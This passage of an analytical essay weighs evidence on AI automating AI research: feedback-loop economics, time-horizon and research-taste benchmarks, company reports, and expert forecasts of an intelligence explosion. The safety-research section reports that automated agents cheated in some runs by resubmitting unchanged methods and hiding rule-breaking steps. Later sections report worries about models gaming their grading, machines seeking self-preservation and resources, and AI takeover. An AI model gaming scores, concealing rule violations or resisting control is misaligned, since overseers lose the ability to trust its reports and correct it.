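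The same history can support both results because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose that over several years wages double, a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold. Researchers are now 20 times as expensive relative to compute. Companies buy so much more compute that wages shrink as a share of their spending, as you would expect if compute can replace researchers. But an experiment at the scale of the largest run now costs 100 times as much, so researchers are 50 times cheaper relative to experiments. Companies that could replace experiments with researchers would have shifted their spending towards researchers, but these companies shifted it towards compute, which is what you would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments.

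So the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Better software doesn't obviously get around this. A company that needs half as much compute for a given experiment can run twice as many, but it will also use the better software to train more capable models. If its experiments have to keep up with those models, it can't run any more of them than before. A better way to predict the results of large experiments from small ones would help. Whitfill and Wu assume that this skill stays constant, but automated researchers might improve it.

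Neither estimate deserves much trust. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. A later estimate from Epoch AI, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. That makes the ratio of research to training compute 27 times higher than the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the definitions may differ. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

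The other figures are also rough. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between their two versions. They say the first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were the right model.

### A threshold for today's loop

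Ho and Whitfill's r describes what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, also provides a test for the present, when people and AI do the research together. Its question is whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no extra staff or chips. This requires three numbers that multiply to more than 1:

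1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the companies' staff and the supply of chips, so the paper puts the return at 1.
2. **The response of research to better AI.** This is how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.
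3. **The response of AI to better software.** Models trained with more compute score higher on the index, by about 4.5 points for each doubling. The paper assumes that doubling software efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. In the units of the formula, this number is 6.5.

Nobody has properly measured the second number, so the paper calculates how large it has to be. For 1 × 6.5 × the second number to exceed 1, the second number must exceed about 0.15, or 15% more research effort per point.

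With a return of 1, research effort must double each time software efficiency doubles to keep the doublings at a steady pace. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to run without new staff or chips, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies hadn't established that AI made programmers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.56, so the loop would have to be about 1.8 times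 as strong to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from employees' reports about their own work in a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Research also needs compute for experiments, so making engineers faster doesn't raise research effort in proportion. So 9% is probably generous as an average for the period.

But that figure is only an average, and the response to better AI seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the last eight of those 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that past gains fell short of the threshold but think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

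The result is also sensitive to the first number. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year, and attribute the highest to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Research effort may also be growing much faster now that companies run so many coding agents. The table keeps the response at 9% a point and changes only the growth rates. The last row is hypothetical.

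| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Yearly growth of research effort | Return to research | Strength of the loop (above 1, it sustains itself) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 times | 10 times | 0.5 | 0.27 |

With Epoch AI's higher estimate, the loop is already strong enough. I wouldn't conclude that it is, since the 9% is probably too high, but the gap between 0.56 and 1 is smaller than the uncertainty in the numbers used to calculate the 0.56.

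Even a loop that passed the test might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to steps that AI can improve and half to steps that it can't. If AI reduced the first half to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency could at most double.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is much weaker

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Naam links his chart of the loop to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* itself estimates the strength at 0.56, more than half of the 1 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

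The paper describes two ways to estimate how research responds to better AI, and their very different answers help explain the gap. One starts from reported productivity, such as the fourfold gain at Anthropic. The other treats AI systems as part of the workforce. Research from 2023 on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer implies that one extra point on the index is worth as much as having about 15% to 30% more AI workers. How much this adds to research as a whole depends on how large a part those workers play, which should roughly match their share of research spending if companies spend sensibly.

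No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to AI workers. If it is 10%, each extra point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.1 to 0.2, which is Naam's range. The second method would agree with the 9% estimate only if AI workers accounted for about 30% to 60% of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, so this comparison supports Naam's view of the present.

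It gives less support to his view of the future. Under the second method, the loop gets stronger as AI workers take a larger share of the spending, and that share is rising fast. The strength would be between about 0.5 and 1 if the share reached 50%, and between about 1 and 2 if it approached 100%. A weak loop today is therefore compatible with Ho and Whitfill's finding that r may be above 1 once AI does all the research.

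Whether the share could get that high depends on σ. If thought can replace experiments, companies with cheap automated researchers will spend a growing share of their budgets on those researchers. If it can't, experiments will take most of the money, the AI workers' share will stay limited, and the loop's strength may never reach 1. Naam's factor of five to ten reasonably describes how far the loop has to go, but not how hard it will be to get there.

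*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith (2026), lists diminishing returns and the exponentially growing cost of progress among the arguments against an intelligence explosion. Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more in research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is good evidence against an effortless explosion, but as with chips, we also need to know whether the difficulty grows faster than the amount of research that better AI can supply.

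Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that we need better data. He also expects progress to remain extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

### How much progress came from algorithms?

All these estimates are attempts to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. The usual method is to attribute to software whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. This assumes that a better algorithm has the same advantage at every scale.

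Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that efficiency gains were greater for larger models. According to Cunningham and colleagues' account of the results, pretraining became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about an eightfold gain and a nearly hundredfold one. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones with a little.

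If gains depend on scale, better algorithms might stop helping once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising software quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it again to 1,000 adds nothing without more compute, so even a million brilliant automated researchers couldn't increase capability further until they had more chips.

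This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow from the evidence, because researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs simply because large runs were what they had. If compute had stayed flat, they would have had more reason to look for ways to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could do the same, though nobody knows how many such improvements are available.

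Recent progress at Anthropic suggests that software improvements haven't run into such a limit yet. Progress there sped up in late 2025, and in a report Smith quotes, METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The report relies on data that aren't public, though. Training compute was also still growing, so the report doesn't show how much software could improve with a fixed supply of chips.

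Better figures for training compute could also change the estimates of the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues note that the figures for models released since 2024 are uncertain. If outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute used to train new models, they have credited compute with progress that came from software. The return to research would then be higher than they thought, and the loop closer to sustaining itself.

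But training compute is only part of the compute a company uses. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. A company might need hardly any more compute to train its next model but much more to discover how to train it.

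## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

Nobody has properly measured how much AI research speeds up when AI improves, although estimates of the feedback loop's strength depend on this figure. The closest evidence comes from testing AI systems on set tasks, comparing them with human experts, and examining what AI companies report about their own work. Set tasks allow the most careful measurement but resemble real research the least. Company reports describe real research, but outsiders can rarely check them.

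### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known test result is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in March 2025, when the best models managed tasks of about an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

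chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

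By May 2026, too few of the tasks were long enough to test the best models. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new and harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

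The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so the tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was much easier to achieve than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours. This affects the interpretation of the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part.

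A bigger limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can check. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result instead of an automatic check. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would have.

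OpenAI's tests on its own research work give a much lower figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of around three hours on this work, about a ninth of METR's highest reading, though the tasks and possibly the models were different. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

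Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google. This gap is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an office, but it is a weak objection to METR, which expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is more important, because if it keeps growing, a doubling every 3.6 months overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful to researchers.

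### Getting more from each experiment

An intelligence explosion would be more likely if good researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate coding agent did the programming for every model, so that better programming would not be mistaken for better research judgment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. For comparison, Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt at each task.

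Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could match their scores with less than half the compute. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Because there were so few tasks, the 95% interval for efficiency is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the true advantage could be slight. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since.

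Their final scores show no such change and have continued to double about every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because a small lead in score can save a lot of compute. Suppose the best expert scores 50 after ten hours of computing, 55 after 20 and 60 after 40. A model that is always five points ahead reaches 60 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient. A model always ten points ahead reaches 60 after ten hours, so it is four times as efficient. The saving matters most to a company with too few chips, but the final score is a better guide to whether AI will make discoveries that people wouldn't.

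TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick a good one. 40 hours on one chip is also far less compute than a full training run uses. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, skill at running small experiments will help less.

### AI as a safety researcher

If faster AI research also sped up work on safety, an intelligence explosion would be less dangerous. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and making up claims. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and checked the scores. The agents could see and build on each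 other's results. The researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents to catch methods that improved scores without improving the model.

The agents found methods that helped with all ten faults. The best methods closed 26% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score for sycophancy, and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). The methods also improved results on the hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

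For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing and revising it, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. The result is therefore weak evidence about who has better ideas and stronger evidence for the value of cheap trial and error, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

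Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. Cheating is easier to catch when a hidden benchmark can expose it, but the most worrying kinds of misalignment have no such benchmark.

### Telling good research from bad

AI does worse at judging research when a computer can't check the answer. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and the model has to pick the better proposal in each pair. Experienced researchers supplied the answers, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their answers 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at a low setting.

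These scores are rough because they come from only 92 pairs. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would score between about 40% and 60% 95 times out of 100, so even the best model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. People find the task hard too. The researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time before they discussed their ratings and dropped the ones they were unsure of.

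METR's November tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Chen and colleagues' agents made progress despite poor judgement because each idea took only half an hour to try. An agent that can try 200 ideas doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. Nobody can afford that many full training runs, so companies still depend on someone's judgement about what to scale up.

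### A trial that METR couldn't repeat

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced programmers who maintained open-source software, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), they were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

METR then began a new experiment but couldn't complete it, because many programmers would no longer work without AI. METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result, though some posts have credited the follow-up with an 18% gain. The people who refuse to give up AI are probably the ones it helps most, so a trial without them would tend to underestimate its benefits.

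The 19% slowdown is out of date, because the AI tools in that trial were far weaker than today's. But the programmers' mistake is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised one such survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

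### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. That estimate measures AI's role in research more directly than a count of code does, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is a vague term.

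OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a similar account. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff now write code faster and run more experiments, but they still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company expects overall progress to increase less than coding speed and the number of experiments.

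Spending has risen. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. That is evidence that the company thinks the agents are valuable, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

### From code to progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this might increase research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model implies that a researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

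Research also needs compute. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that the overall pace of research rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55, so multiplying output by 2.8 would multiply the pace by about 1.8. The table applies both formulas to three figures for code. The first is adjusted for the extra length of code written with AI, using Kwa's rough estimate from the 2025 trial that programmers wrote 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The last is Anthropic's figure for the third quarter, which has a different baseline.

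| Increase in code | Increase in each researcher's output | Increase in overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.8 times |

The figure in the last row is probably too high. As code gets easier to write, people write more of it that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the connections between a project's tasks, which nobody would have built by hand. Writing code with AI is also fun, so researchers may do more of it than their work requires.

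Still, the increase in code is informative. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to thinking, reading and discussion, a researcher who had spent half the day coding could sensibly use at most twice as much code, because the other work would then fill the whole day. Either the extra code is worth something, or Anthropic's staff are wasting a lot of effort. Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. This estimate excludes any help AI gives with their other work.

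### Has progress actually sped up?

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company. On its main public measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress in the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

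Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of this to AI, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep them from competitors, so outsiders can't check those reasons. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, which makes them more credible than a company's account of itself.

A few data points can also fit more than one explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's progress jumped once, when its Mythos models arrived, and then continued at about 1.6 times the earlier rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. A company can get a one-off jump by building a bigger model sooner than usual, without its researchers becoming more productive. METR rejects faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a jump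 followed by a milder acceleration would still be less alarming than a lasting doubling of the rate.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so software improvements would have to come perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Those improvements depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

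Staff at Anthropic informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, which seems to fit the calculation. But each step in the calculation magnifies any error in the one before. Similar steps give a gain of only two to three times at the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast. The 2025 trial of programmers also showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. By early November, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is that same doubling. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

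Evidence of acceleration from outside Anthropic covers a narrow range of abilities. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, and companies have concentrated their training on them. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration on a fourth measure, though it had little earlier data for comparison. Programming and mathematics are very important to AI research, so progress in them could speed up the loop even if AI's judgement improved slowly.

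Progress can speed up without an intelligence explosion having begun. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute makes extra research labour nearly useless. But a shortage could still start to matter later, if AI supplies far more labour and the number of chips doesn't keep up.

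## What experts expect, and how much their forecasts are worth

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but no measurement can show whether it will keep accelerating. Many people therefore ask what AI experts expect. The experts disagree widely, and their answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

### What AI researchers said

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the group wrote in October 2023 to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied, and each could claim a $50 reward. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in 2025 its *FAQ* still described the new results as coming soon.

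A random group of the survey's respondents read this argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology in general, including AI itself, and in under five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" (over ten times as fast). They then answered the question, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?" The table compares the 299 answers with those from the 2016 edition, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

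| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument was probably right and 47% thought it was probably wrong. Opinion had hardly changed since 2016, even though ChatGPT had been released in the meantime.

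The question covers all of technology, including drugs and power stations. Someone who expects AI to do years of AI research in months could still answer "unlikely", because clinical trials and construction would take as long as before. The answers also predate nearly all the evidence about AI doing AI research.

Other respondents considered what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. So the typical respondent thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but over decades.

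The survey also quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a machine's goals may not match human values and, much like Bostrom, that a capable machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Of the 1,322 people who answered the question about his argument, 86% thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 5% said the problem wasn't real.

### How much the wording matters

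In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that respondents collectively gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047. A different group, asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. Having to think first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, may have affected the second group's answers.

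Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. People asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. When people were asked for the chance for particular years instead, their answers implied it was 34 years away.

The survey's answers about human extinction were inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. When the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have had similar views. Any single number from such a survey could easily be off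 by a factor of two.

### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who ignored an invitation to take the survey. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis.

AI Impacts has a good reply to the charge that worried people skewed the results. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to take part, which supports part of Mitchell's suspicion, but seniority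 made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes.

Dietterich's objection is harder to answer. The forecasts are still guesses even if the sample is representative, and AI Impacts agrees that there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. The survey is better evidence of what researchers believe, and is enough to refute a company's claim that no serious scientist worries about losing control of AI.

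Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, about 35% of those asked said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, though, so some of the change may come from the wording.

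### A panel on the speed of progress

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would match reality best and a 28% chance that the slow one would. The institute at first presented these figures as the chances that the scenarios would happen, but agreed to correct this after a critic objected. The objection was fair, because a scenario can be the closest of the three without coming true.

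The panel's experts also thought faster AI progress would be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they put the risk of a deadly global catastrophe caused by AI five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of the world's population.

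### A warning from inside the field

The most prominent recent warning is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which includes the calculation in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that, in some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

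They say an explosion is far from certain, but they want governments to prepare without waiting to find out whether one is coming. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), they suggest requiring companies to report incidents, let outsiders evaluate their systems and test powerful models under safety rules. They also suggest creating ways to pause some of the work. Preparing early is sensible if an explosion would leave too little time to set these measures up once it had begun, even if one probably won't happen.

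The signatures show that people with inside knowledge take the possibility seriously. They are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

### Three forecasts from November 2026

Three well-known forecasts from November 2026 concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave the most cautious forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

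Patel, by contrast, had recently shortened his own forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

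The strength of that reason depends on how much AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof, and can also measure whether a change makes a small model more accurate. But when the best model in Anthropic's TASTE test had to pick the better of two research proposals, its choices were barely distinguishable from guessing. AI's progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence that it will soon do the measurable parts of AI research extremely well, but weaker evidence that it will soon be good at choosing what to work on.

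Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is more worried than either of them. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano said in an interview with Patel that a takeover was possible within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In September, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, had already quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

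Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 support the second worry, but they don't show that a model would try to take over, or that it could. A forecast of "high risk" is also too vague to score, since it could mean a 15% chance or an 80% one.

Even on Erdil's view, there is a one-in-five chance of AI better than any expert within about two years, which would justify a great deal of preparation.

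### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed forecast anyone can check. The scenario describes the next few years period by period. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race ahead.

*AI 2027* misled some readers with its title. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but they put most of the probability on later years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028. It suggests treating the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

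In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the original forecast, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as coding agents that work more like employees, were on schedule. They also compared some results with a public forecasting survey for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse.

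| Prediction | Source | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best score on the same benchmark by the end of 2025 | Public survey | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | *AI 2027* | June 2025 | October 2025 |

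The public survey's forecasters also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Both sets of forecasters therefore overestimated progress on the benchmark and underestimated revenue, while *AI 2027* also expected the $500 billion valuation too early. This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, though *AI 2027* had the advantage of grading its own. One of its graphs also contained an error. AI's time horizons grew at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, but they were slightly ahead of the curve the *AI 2027* model should have produced.

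At 75% of the original pace, the events the scenario predicted for 2027 would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But its early predictions were mostly about steady progress. A forecaster could get all of those right and still be wrong about whether AI will then improve itself explosively.

### A forecast that keeps moving

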